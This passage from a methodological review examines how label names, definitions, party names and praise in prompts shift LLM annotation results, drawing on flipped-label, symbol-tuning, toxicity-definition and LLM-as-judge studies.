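| Flipped words | Negative / Positive | 64.63 |

Apart from the flipped words, all the names give accuracies within 2 points of one another. The written reasoning probably explains much of this stability. When Sun and colleagues removed the labels from the demonstrations, accuracy fell only from 96.80 to 96.53 percent, so the model could rely mostly on the clues and reasoning. Prompts that contain only texts and labels may be more sensitive to the choice of name.

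The figure for flipped words is ambiguous because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers scored those answers. If they counted "negative" as correct for a favourable review, as the table's layout suggests, the model followed the flipped mapping on nearly two thirds of the reviews. If they scored against the ordinary meanings, it did so on about a third. One of the paper's demonstrations also includes the reasoning "the sentiment of the input is positive" just before the label. If the researchers flipped the labels but left such reasoning unchanged, the reasoning in each demonstration contradicted its label.

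### Training on arbitrary labels

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, tried to make models rely less on familiar names. Symbol tuning is further training on prompts that contain demonstrations but no instructions, and in which arbitrary symbols replace the labels. A prompt might label favourable reviews "Foo" and unfavourable ones "Bar", so the model can find out what the task is only by comparing the demonstrations. The researchers used 22 datasets and about 30,000 symbols, including integers, combinations of characters and unrelated words. They then tested Flan-PaLM models on eleven other datasets, with four demonstrations per category. Average accuracy before and after symbol tuning, in percent, was:

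| Model | Ordinary labels and an instruction | Ordinary labels only | Arbitrary labels and an instruction | Arbitrary labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Random guessing would average 42.4 percent, so before symbol tuning the smallest model had learned almost nothing from demonstrations with arbitrary labels. Symbol tuning improved every model in that condition, but it made the smallest model 6 to 7 points worse with ordinary labels. A team using a small model for annotation would have to weigh that loss against the gain.

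Symbol tuning made models more likely to follow flipped labels, even though its training data contained none. On six two-category datasets, agreement with the flipped mapping rose by 26.5 points for the smallest model, 33.7 for the middle one and 34.0 for the largest. Before tuning, the models scored far below random guessing because they kept giving the usual labels. Tuning made them do this less often, but their average was still not significantly better than guessing, so they were not reliably applying the new mapping. They did clearly follow the flipped labels on a few datasets.

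The researchers also varied how much symbol-tuning data they mixed with ordinary instruction-tuning data. A share of 16 percent was enough to change results with arbitrary labels considerably, and performance on flipped labels kept improving as the share rose.

### A measure that can only be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) makes the strongest claim that demonstrations can't override familiar label names, at least in small models. The paper tests eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using one, two, four or eight demonstrations. The flipped condition swaps the labels in two-category tasks and shifts each label to the next one in tasks with three or four categories, so that "entailment" becomes "neutral", for example.

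Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an accuracy of 47.4 percent on SST-2 with eight flipped demonstrations, compared with 90.4 percent with none. The paper's main result, however, is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompting cannot overcome the meanings of label names.

The override rate cannot support this conclusion, because no possible set of answers could make it anything but zero. The paper defines it as

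P(answer = true label and answer = flipped label)

To count as an override, an answer would have to match both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible. For a favourable review, for example, the true label is POS and the flipped label is NEG. Every model would therefore score zero, whether it followed the flipped demonstrations perfectly or ignored them, and so would a person. The same holds for the tasks with three or four categories, since shifting every label by one means that no flipped label matches the true one.

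The paper reports that the rate was zero in all 320 combinations of model, task and random seed, but repeating the calculation adds no evidence. The related claim that models lose accuracy whenever they follow flipped demonstrations is also true by definition on two-category tasks, because every answer that switches from the true label to the flipped one lowers accuracy.

The abstract describes the override rate differently, as "correctness under flipped semantics". That would be a sensible measure, and the paper reports it as prompt alignment, the share of answers that match the flipped label, whether or not they match anything else.

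### How far eight demonstrations moved the models

With flipped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label on 52.6 percent of SST-2 reviews. With eight correctly labelled demonstrations, it gave the opposite label on only 7.5 percent, which were its ordinary errors. If it had followed the flipped demonstrations as well as the correct ones, it would have given the flipped label on 92.5 percent. Flipping the labels therefore raised this share by 45 points, about half of the possible 85.

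Random guessing would also produce about 50 percent agreement with the flipped labels, so that result doesn't mean the model learned the flipped rule and applied it to half of the reviews. The average may combine some sets of demonstrations that worked well with others that hardly worked, or the conflict may have left the model's answers almost unrelated to the reviews. Agreement well above 50 percent would be better evidence that a model had adopted the flipped rule.

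Some models reached that level. The next table shows the percentage of each model's answers that matched the labeling in its eight demonstrations. ETHOS is a hate speech dataset. The flipped figures are 100 minus the published accuracy, because the paper excludes answers without a usable label.

| Model | SST-2, correct labels | SST-2, flipped labels | ETHOS, correct labels | ETHOS, flipped labels |
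|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 91.9 | 62.6 | 75.2 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5 | 52.6 | 66.8 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7 | 44.2 | 68.4 | 40.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8 | 39.1 | 72.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 47.9 | 78.1 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 84.2 | 33.1 | 73.0 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7 | 18.4 | 69.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1 | 37.0 | 75.1 | 56.9 |

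The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, without instruction tuning, followed the flipped labels on 62.6 percent of the SST-2 reviews. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, Mistral-7B-Instruct followed them on 63.0 percent. The ETHOS results look stronger but need more caution, because without demonstrations the base Llama model was right on only 40.5 percent of the texts and so already matched the flipped labels on 59.5 percent. Correct demonstrations are a fairer baseline, and switching from correct to flipped labels raised the model's agreement with the flipped labels from 24.8 to 65.4 percent.

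The base Llama model followed flipped labels more often than its instruction-tuned version on four of the five two-category datasets. Wei, Lu and colleagues found a similar difference between PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

The number of demonstrations also mattered a great deal. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST-2 was 86.6 percent with one flipped demonstration, 76.4 with two, 68.6 with four and 47.4 with eight. Eight was the largest number tested, and accuracy was still falling steeply at that point. Wei, Lu and colleagues used 32 demonstrations for a two-category task, so the two studies don't test the same thing.

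The results still support a weaker form of the anchoring claim. Eight flipped demonstrations had less influence than eight correct ones for every model in the table, often by a wide margin. The claim holds best on tasks with more than two categories. On AG News, which has four topics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label for 43.9 percent of the articles, the shifted label for 20.8 percent and another valid label for 35.3 percent. The demonstrations disrupted its answers without getting it to adopt the new mapping, much as the moved definitions did to Mistral-7B on the reports of violence in Pakistan. The eight demonstrations included only about two examples of each topic.

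It is unclear how much of this resistance comes from the label names. Every prompt began with an instruction that used the labels in their ordinary sense, such as to classify the sentiment of a review "as POS or NEG", so a model that answered POS for a favourable review was following the instruction even though the demonstrations contradicted it. The paper also has no condition with placeholder labels, which would show how well the models learn from eight demonstrations when the names don't interfere. The 74-point gap between "Foo" and flipped labels is therefore better evidence of anchoring than this paper's results.

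### More demonstrations and newer models

At least one later study found that models can learn rearranged labels if they get enough examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) rearranged the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" in demonstrations taken from financial news. Learning the new mapping took substantially more demonstrations than the study's other tasks, such as answering questions in the manner of a given personality. The study's main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Krishna Kumar had also examined most closely. The result is consistent with the idea that a label's usual meaning increases the amount of evidence a model needs to learn a new mapping, but doesn't prevent the model from learning it.

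Two other studies give mixed results. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested improved on the flipped mapping as demonstrations accumulated, though improving on a model's own starting point is a weaker result than following the new mapping reliably. The models included some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, built on state-space designs that process text differently from most language models. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), the task was to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Demonstrations alone worked very poorly, and fine-tuning did significantly better.

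Demonstrations can also override familiar label names without teaching a new mapping. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters short descriptions of animals to label "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", the models preferred "dog" for descriptions of dogs at most 12 percent of the time, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the demonstrations used both labels. When the demonstrations used varied nonsense words as labels, "dog" received less than 0.2 percent of the probability, and those words together received 42 to 67 percent.

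Liu's explanation is that the models treat the labels in the demonstrations as the complete list of possible answers. Their ordinary knowledge of dogs was evidently not strong enough to make them use a label missing from the demonstrations. In a flipped-label test both names appear, so copying from the list doesn't determine which one the model chooses, and associations from training may have more influence. A team using few demonstrations should therefore check that every category appears among them, since such a model may be nearly unable to produce a missing label.

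Searches in December 2026 found no flipped-label tests from 2025 or 2026 on larger models or on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, though such tests may exist. The older evidence is mixed. Larger models followed flipped demonstrations more often, but instruction tuning made models follow them less, and current models are both larger and more heavily tuned than PaLM. GPT-4 reversed film-review labels almost perfectly when explicitly told to, but that doesn't show how a model responds when the demonstrations are the only sign that the labels have changed.

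## Toxic, hateful and offensive: labels that carry a judgement

Words such as "toxic", "hateful" and "offensive" condemn the texts they describe, and research teams define them differently. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of a player in an online game who writes "you are awful at this". A game company may count the message as toxic because it insults another player, but a hate speech project would not count it, because it does not attack anyone's race, religion or other group identity.

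Their study, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They tested nine models, from Mistral-7B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets:

| Dataset | What the definition covers | Texts with the label, percent | Similarity (DSF) | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter Hate | Hatred or insults aimed at a group over race, religion or similar | 5.8 | 0.80 | 90.1 |
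| GameTox (game chat) | Hate, threats, extremism, insults and anything else that spoils the game | 42.5 | 0.78 | 90.2 |
| OLID (tweets) | Profanity, insults and threats | 33.2 | 0.71 | 75.1 |
| Fox News (comments) | Threats or demeaning remarks based on identity | 28.5 | 0.65 | 72.3 |
| Jigsaw (forum comments) | Rude or disrespectful comments likely to make someone leave | 9.6 | 0.46 | 70.5 |

The last two columns are averages for six open models. The accuracy figures come from prompts that gave the label name and no definition.

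### Comparing a model's idea of toxicity with the dataset's

The similarity column shows Definition-Specific Familiarity (DSF), which measures how closely a model's own account of a label name matches the dataset's definition. Casanova and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Give the model only the name of the concept, such as "toxic", and ask it to "describe, in your own words, what content qualifies".
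2. Pass the model's answer and the dataset's full definition through a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, *a* and *b*, as (a · b) / (|a| |b|). It is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with six different encoders and take the average.

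DSF therefore estimates the distance between the background concept a label name brings to mind and the systematized concept a team wrote down. It needs no human-labelled texts.

The researchers added a sixth dataset, a second Jigsaw collection, and compared DSF with accuracy across 54 model-dataset pairs. The plain correlation was 0.74, but much of that reflects differences among the datasets. For example, Jigsaw has both the lowest similarity and the lowest accuracy in the table, and its similarity may be low partly because its definition is a single sentence. To remove such differences, the researchers calculated a partial correlation, which in effect compares models only with other models on the same dataset. It was 0.41 (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), which accounts for about 17 percent of the remaining variation in accuracy.

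Memorising the datasets might also have raised accuracy, so the researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of a text and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. Three such measures had partial correlations with accuracy between −0.15 and −0.19, so memorisation does not explain the result. The DSF correlation was also positive, at 0.34, in a small test on irony and subjectivity.

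Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. The calculation controls for the dataset but not for the model's general ability, and a more capable model may both describe toxicity more fully and classify texts better. The researchers chose this version of DSF over two others because it correlated most strongly with performance, which tends to overstate the correlation. A model's description of a concept may also differ from the standard it applies when it labels texts.

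Accuracy is also hard to interpret here. If the sample of Twitter Hate kept the original proportions, a program that never flagged a tweet would have been right 94.2 percent of the time, a higher accuracy than the models achieved. On a dataset like that, a model can raise its accuracy just by using the label less often, so DSF may partly predict how readily a model applies the label "hateful" rather than how well it applies the definition.

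### How often a fuller prompt corrects an error

Casanova and colleagues then took the texts that a model had labelled wrongly with only the label name and tried fuller prompts. The rescue rate is the share of these errors that a fuller prompt corrects:

Rescue rate = P(correct with the fuller prompt | wrong with the name only)

The rescue rate was 34.8 percent overall. The models also stated their confidence in each answer, from 0 to 100. The rescue rate was highest, at 51.8 percent, for errors with a stated confidence between 60 and 70, and only 20.8 percent for errors with a stated confidence above 90. Larger models were not reliably easier to correct. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, had the highest rate, at 44.2 percent, and Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, had the lowest, at 27.8 percent.

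The overall rate pools several kinds of prompt, including some with definitions borrowed from other datasets, and there is no particular reason to expect those definitions to correct wrong answers. The published figures allow an estimate of the rate for the dataset's own definition. Adding that definition changed 11.3 percent of answers and raised average accuracy from 80.3 to 82.0 percent. With only two possible labels, every changed answer became either right or wrong, so about 6.5 percent of all answers became right and 4.8 percent became wrong. Since 19.7 percent were wrong to begin with, the rescue rate was about 33 percent. The borrowed definitions alone therefore don't explain the low overall rate.

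The definition also seems to have changed the models' threshold more than their ability to tell toxic texts from others. Casanova and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. It averaged 0.868 with the name alone and 0.864 with the correct definition, even though accuracy rose. The scores presumably come from the models' stated confidence, which is a rough guide.

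Some confident errors may be due to mistakes in the human labels. If a human coder mislabelled a comment, a model that applies the definition correctly will be marked wrong, and no prompt should change its answer. To check whether bias against particular identity groups had caused such mislabelling, the researchers repeated the analysis on the second Jigsaw collection, whose creators had tried to reduce that bias. Rescue rates were similar to those found before, at 25 to 38 percent. This makes bias an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out ordinary disagreement about what is rude.

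They also tried to correct the models' errors over three turns, first with a few demonstrations, then with the definition, and finally with a request to reconsider. After the third turn, the models had corrected only 18.7 percent of their errors, and 8.5 percent of those they had made confidently. Each turn included the model's earlier answers and confidence scores, which may have made the model more likely to repeat them.

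Prompts helped more on irony and subjectivity, whose names carry less condemnation than "toxic". On those tasks, demonstrations corrected 45.0 percent of the errors and raised average accuracy from 65.1 to 78.8 percent, compared with a gain of only about one percentage point on the toxicity datasets. Prompts may be less able to override the usual meaning of a condemning word. But accuracy on irony and subjectivity also started much lower, which left more room to improve, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

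### Definitions from other datasets

To find out whether models follow a definition that doesn't belong to the task, Casanova and colleagues kept each dataset's label name and supplied a definition from somewhere else. One prompt might ask whether a forum comment is toxic but define hate speech, which requires an attack on someone's identity. They used the definitions from the five datasets and one more, from CONDA, another collection of game chat. The table gives averages for all nine models, in percent or percentage points:

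| Definition supplied | Accuracy | Answers changed from name-only prompt | Difference in share of texts flagged | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0 | 11.3 | reference | 88.1 |
| Fox News hate speech (narrow) | 82.6 | 17.5 | −7.2 | 90.6 |
| Twitter hate speech (narrow) | 78.5 | 23.1 | −12.1 | 88.1 |
| GameTox toxicity (medium) | 79.6 | 15.4 | +0.5 | 86.5 |
| OLID offensive language (medium) | 81.9 | 10.9 | +5.1 | 89.1 |
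| Jigsaw general toxicity (broad) | 81.1 | 9.2 | +8.8 | 85.0 |
| CONDA gaming toxicity (broad) | 76.4 | 13.3 | +13.1 | 88.5 |

Narrow definitions lowered the share of texts that models flagged by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broader ones mostly raised it. The baseline for these changes is unclear, because the paper defines the difference as the share the model flagged minus the share the human coders flagged, but the reference in its table is the dataset's own definition. The direction of the changes makes sense with either baseline.

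Models do respond to a definition that a researcher might plausibly write, which is more encouraging than the results of the reassignment tests. A hate speech definition in a toxicity task doesn't look like a misprint. It is also easier to follow than a reassigned label, because the model only has to use the same label more or less often, rather than give a familiar word an unrelated meaning.

The label name in the answer stayed the same, but the wording around it changed. Most of the borrowed definitions, as the researchers print them, begin with their own names, such as "Hate Speech:" or "Toxic:". A model may therefore have flagged fewer comments after reading a hate speech definition because it followed the rule about identity, or because it reacted to the words "hate speech", which people ordinarily apply to fewer things than "toxic".

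Casanova and colleagues also note that the Fox News definition gave slightly higher accuracy than the datasets' own definitions, and suggest that a "wrong" definition sometimes fits a model's existing concept better. The comparison doesn't support this, because the averages cover different datasets. The Fox News definition counts as borrowed only on the other four datasets, so its average leaves out the Fox News comments, which are among the hardest texts to classify. When the six open models are given only the label name, leaving out those comments raises their average accuracy by about 1.8 points, three times the Fox News definition's 0.6-point advantage.

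On the Fox News comments, the six open models averaged 78.4 percent with the Twitter hate speech definition and 61.6 percent with the gaming definition. Fox News and Twitter Hate both require an attack on identity, so the Twitter definition was nearly the right one for the task. The researchers compare this 17-point gap with an average difference of 5 points between models and conclude that careful definition matters more than choosing a better model. However, the gap is an extreme case, since it comes from one dataset and a definition poorly suited to it. Averaged over datasets, a model's best and worst results differed by 4.6 to 9.1 points.

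A model that readily follows a new definition can also make new errors when the definition is bad. With the Twitter hate speech definition, Mistral-Small corrected 73.7 percent of its earlier errors but got 21.0 percent of its earlier correct answers wrong, the highest figure for any combination of model and definition.

The models' stated confidence did not reveal a mismatch. It averaged 87.0 with the name alone and stayed between 85.0 and 90.6 with every definition. Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure but also offer a more charitable reading, in which the number reflects how sure the model is given its instructions. A human coder with the wrong codebook might be just as confident. Under either reading, a team can't find a bad definition by looking for low confidence.

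### Models that avoid harmful labels and models that overuse them

Models can also differ greatly from one another with the same prompt. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on tweets from TweetEval, a collection of classification tasks. Kotte submitted a version to the Trustworthy AI for Good workshop at ICML 2026, and the conference's website lists it with a slightly different subtitle. Casanova and colleagues' study, by contrast, appeared in the main conference.

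Kotte reports the false benign rate, which is the share of harmful tweets that the model labels harmless, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless tweets that it labels harmful. The last two columns below are calculated from these rates with the signal detection formula from the first section. The cut-off is measured in standard deviations above the average harmless tweet, and a lower cut-off means the model uses the label more readily.

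| Task and model | False benign rate | False alarm rate | Separation (d′) | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Zephyr | 0.316 | 0.239 | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| Hate speech, Mistral | 0.051 | 0.604 | 1.37 | −0.26 |
| Hate speech, Qwen 2.5 | 0.065 | 0.533 | 1.43 | −0.08 |
| Offensive language, Zephyr | 0.729 | 0.031 | 1.26 | 1.87 |
| Offensive language, Mistral | 0.312 | 0.165 | 1.46 | 0.97 |
| Offensive language, Qwen 2.5 | 0.263 | 0.181 | 1.55 | 0.91 |

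Zephyr missed nearly three quarters of the offensive tweets but hardly ever labelled an inoffensive one as offensive. In the hate speech task, Mistral labelled 60 percent of the harmless tweets as hateful. Kotte calls these patterns leniency bias and overcorrection. Within each task, the models separated harmful from harmless tweets about equally well. They differed mostly in their cut-off for applying the label, which varied by almost a full standard deviation.

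The difference in thresholds greatly affects estimates of how common hate speech is. The human coders labelled 43.0 percent of 500 tweets as hate speech, while Mistral labelled 75.2 percent and Qwen 70.6 percent. Zephyr's figure was also 43.0 percent, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. It missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 others, which a comparison of the totals alone would not reveal.

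Kotte also tried telling the models that they were committed to safety, describing them as deterministic labelling functions, and letting them reason before answering. None of these prompts solved the problem. Mistral's estimate of hate speech ranged from 65.0 to 75.2 percent across the four prompts, and Zephyr's from 36.6 to 47.0.

These results don't show that the condemning words caused the errors. The prompts listed the labels, as in "either non-hate or hate speech", but didn't define them. Mistral may apply the term "hate speech" more broadly than the dataset's coders did. If so, it would flag too many tweets under any name it treated as equivalent. The three models also differ in their training, including safety training, so Kotte makes no claim about the cause.

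Two results suggest that harshness alone does not explain why models avoid a label. First, all three models had a lower cut-off for "hate speech" than for "offensive", although "hate speech" is the more serious accusation. This is weak evidence because the two tasks use different tweets. Second, all three models underused "against", which carries no condemnation. Human coders gave that label to 67.5 percent of 280 tweets about abortion, but Zephyr gave it to 27.9 percent and the other two models to 43.9 percent each, labelling more tweets "none" instead. Kotte describes this as neutrality bias. Alternatively, many tweets may only imply their author's position, and a model without a definition may label an implied position "none".

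Larger systems also disagree with one another. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven hate speech detection systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the University of Pennsylvania, the researchers generated 1.3 million sentences, a minority of them neutral or positive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in a sentence that praised the group, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. GPT-4o was among the most measured, but it still flags some comments that human coders consider harmless. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) examines how far offensive words in those comments account for its false alarms. Whether a slur in a compliment counts as hate speech depends on the definition, so some of the disagreement between systems may come from different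 concepts of hate speech rather than different thresholds for flagging it.

### The missing comparison

Casanova and colleagues kept the label name and changed the definition, while Kotte used no definitions and did not change the label names. Neither varied the evaluative word while holding the definition fixed, as in the invented comparison of "hateful" with "Category A".

Searches in December 2026 found no study that made such a comparison for "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive", or for "misinformation", "propaganda", "biased" or "harmful", though one may exist. The tests with the closest designs, such as those in Mishra and colleagues' work and *When F1 Is Not Enough*, replace or hide label names while keeping the definitions, but they use political categories whose names are mostly descriptive.

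Several studies of harmful language change something close to the label name. *"HOT" ChatGPT* (2023) asked the model in separate prompts whether a comment was hateful, offensive or toxic, but each word came with its own definition, so the word and the definition changed together. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), the model answered 1 or 0, which removes the evaluative word from the output, but every prompt still asked whether the text was "hate speech". *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) also kept the evaluative words in the prompt. The model answered with the codes OL and HS, which the instruction spelled out as "offensive language" and "hate speech".

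Chakrabarti and colleagues varied the definition further. Some of their training policies differed only in a detail, such as whether a hate speech policy protected a particular group. But their model never had to write "hateful", so the experiment doesn't show how that word would affect its answers. Mohammadi and colleagues moved definitions among the names "hatespeech", "offensive" and "normal" but tried no neutral names. *AnnoBERT* (2022) compared "hate" and "not" with "yes" and "no", but its classifier learns from human labels, so it can learn what "yes" means without a written definition.

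The most systematic comparison of evaluative words is from 2023. Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *Respectful or Toxic?*, combined five names for hateful texts with five names for other texts and tested all 25 pairs on eight datasets. They used BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, older models that fill in missing words. The researchers appended "This text is" to each post and checked which of the two names the model considered more likely to come next. Six of the best pairs, averaged over models and datasets, were:

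| Name for other texts | Name for hateful texts | F1, other texts | F1, hateful texts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| respectful | toxic | 27.3 | 58.2 | 42.7 |
| respectful | hateful | 18.6 | 63.9 | 41.3 |
| polite | toxic | 28.3 | 53.8 | 41.0 |
| polite | hateful | 24.4 | 59.4 | 41.9 |
| positive | hateful | 34.6 | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| positive | offensive | 19.4 | 63.9 | 41.7 |

Replacing "toxic" with "hateful" raised F1 on hateful texts by nearly 6 points, whether the other label was "respectful" or "polite". It lowered F1 on non-hateful texts by 4 to 9 points, and macro-F1 changed by less than 2 points. We would expect this pattern if the models applied "hateful" more often than "toxic" but distinguished the two classes about equally well. We would expect the opposite pattern if they applied the stronger word less often.

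But the result is weak evidence about current models. A macro-F1 near 42 is lower than random guessing would score on evenly split data, and in a fill-in-the-blank test a model can choose a word simply because it is common after "This text is". The prompts had no definitions. All five names for hateful texts ("harmful", "abusive", "offensive", "hateful" and "toxic") are condemning, so the experiment never compares an evaluative word with a neutral description. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also tested two instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5 and mT0, but only with "respectful" and "toxic". They acknowledge that other names might have suited those models better.

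Mu and colleagues' synonym tests on hate speech have the same gap, because they too compared words like "Hateful" and "Toxic" without definitions.

A team might try to fill the gap by asking for "yes" or "no" instead of "hateful" or "not hateful", but this introduces a different bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a yes/no question ties the verdict to a particular answer word and to its position in the prompt, so reversing the question changes several things at once. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) put the same questions to 14 models in positive and negative form and found noticeably different judgements, with some model families tending to agree and others to reject. If a model flagged more posts with "yes" than with "hateful", it might be less reluctant to condemn them, or it might just tend to say yes. *Large Language Models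 in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the same model can also rate an implicitly abusive sentence as harmful with one prompt template and neutral with another. A difference between two label names in one template could therefore disappear in another.

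## Loaded words outside the label list: party names, authorship and praise

Words in the prompt that aren't labels can also shift a model's answers. For example, a prompt may name the party behind a manifesto sentence or the author of a report. Several experiments change only such a word and keep the text and the possible answers the same.

### Party names on immigration statements

The best-documented case began with a study of human coders. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, removed every reference to the party, and attached party names at random. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could be attributed to "We Greens", the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party, or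 left anonymous. Ten coders each read every statement once and judged its stance on immigration as positive, negative, or neutral/unclear.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the last two with 70 billion parameters. Each model labelled all five versions of every statement in separate conversations. The researchers repeated this ten times and used the most frequent answer. Compared with anonymous statements, the average changes in percentage points were:

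| Party named | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The name "People's Party" had a much smaller effect, towards negative labels, which was significant only when the analysis allowed for differences between statements. With the other three names, all four models shifted in the direction of each party's reputation. The Llama models responded more strongly to the Greens' name than the OpenAI models did, and were also the most sensitive to the People's Party's name.

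People used party names too, but in the original experiment only the Greens and the Freedom Party had a detectable effect. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence models more than people, though how much more depends on the calculation. An earlier version of their study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), estimates the effect for a typical statement, which the models mostly label neutral when no party is named. Naming the Greens raised the probability of a positive label by 45.6 points for the models, compared with 22 points for people. The 13.9 points in the table are based on the same model answers but averaged over all the statements, many of which are so clear that no party name would change the label.

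GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were about 25 points more likely than people to call a Freedom Party statement negative, but this comparison needs care because the models also used that label more often for anonymous statements. When a statement looked negative without a party name, the models called the Freedom Party version negative nearly every time, while people did so 80 percent of the time. The human figure partly reflects ordinary disagreement between coders, because different people read the different versions.

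When the Social Democrats' name appeared, GPT-4o changed 18 percent of its labels from neutral to positive and none from neutral to negative, whereas people changed neutral labels in both directions about equally often. The model seems to have used the party's reputation to label ambiguous statements. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's coders also relied on party names when statements were ambiguous, but only for the two parties at the extremes.

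Telling the models not to take the party into account left the shifts about as large, and the Greens' and Social Democrats' names raised the share of positive labels slightly more than before. The instruction leaves the name in the prompt and mentions the party a second time, so deleting the name is safer. Asking the models to answer as an average citizen or as a poorly informed one also increased the shifts a little.

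The effect depended on the subject. The researchers added party names to 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them about less divisive issues. The four names no longer had systematically different effects, although adding any party name made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose "negative" and GPT-4o less likely. The models apparently used the name mainly when it helped predict the party's position. If "Freedom Party" simply had unpleasant associations that affected how the models read any text, it should have made these statements look more negative than the other names did.

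The party name is useful evidence if the researcher wants to know what a speaker meant. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could be a promise of help or a threat, and Vallejo Vera and Driggers point out that the speaker's party helps a reader decide. The name causes trouble if the researcher is comparing manifestos to find out where the parties stand, because the labels would then partly reflect the parties' reputations. If the Freedom Party softened its position, a model that relied on its name would understate the change. If the researcher has told the model to ignore the party, using its name is an error whatever the purpose of the project.

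### A bad plan called "optimal"

It is harder to justify treating praise for the item being judged as evidence. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, asked ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 to rate plans for defending a computer network. Each plan was a set of security measures, such as backups or multi-factor login, chosen within a budget. The prompt listed the steps an attacker could take and the measures that applied to each, so a model could work out roughly how well a plan protected the weakest route.

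An algorithm had calculated one plan as the best possible under the study's assumptions. Another was deliberately bad, since it spent at least 80 percent of the budget and still left the attacker a good chance of success. Six more plans came from the four models and two simple rules. The judges chose one of six ratings for each plan, which the researchers converted to numbers from 1 ("very bad") to 6 ("excellent"). The plans first had neutral names, such as "defender_A". The researchers then gave one plan a loaded name and left the others anonymous:

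| Plan | New name | Score when anonymous | Score with new name | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | "optimal defender" | 4.82 | 5.80 | +0.98 |
| Bad | "optimal defender" | 1.76 | 3.44 | +1.68 |
| Best | "poor strategy" | 4.82 | 4.38 | −0.44 |

The first condition tests whether praise raises the rating of a plan that already deserves it, the second whether praise raises the rating of a bad plan, and the third whether blame lowers the rating of a good one. The largest change was in the second, where the same bad plan went from slightly below "bad" to about halfway between "average" and "good". In 26 percent of cases, it was rated higher than the best plan had been when presented anonymously.

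The effect was stronger when the instructions were vaguer. In the main prompt, the researchers asked the judges to evaluate how much each plan reduced the risk from the attacker's best route. When the researchers asked only for strengths and weaknesses, the bad plan called "optimal" beat the anonymous best plan in 43 percent of cases. When they also asked for numerical scores instead of ratings in words, it won in 71 percent.

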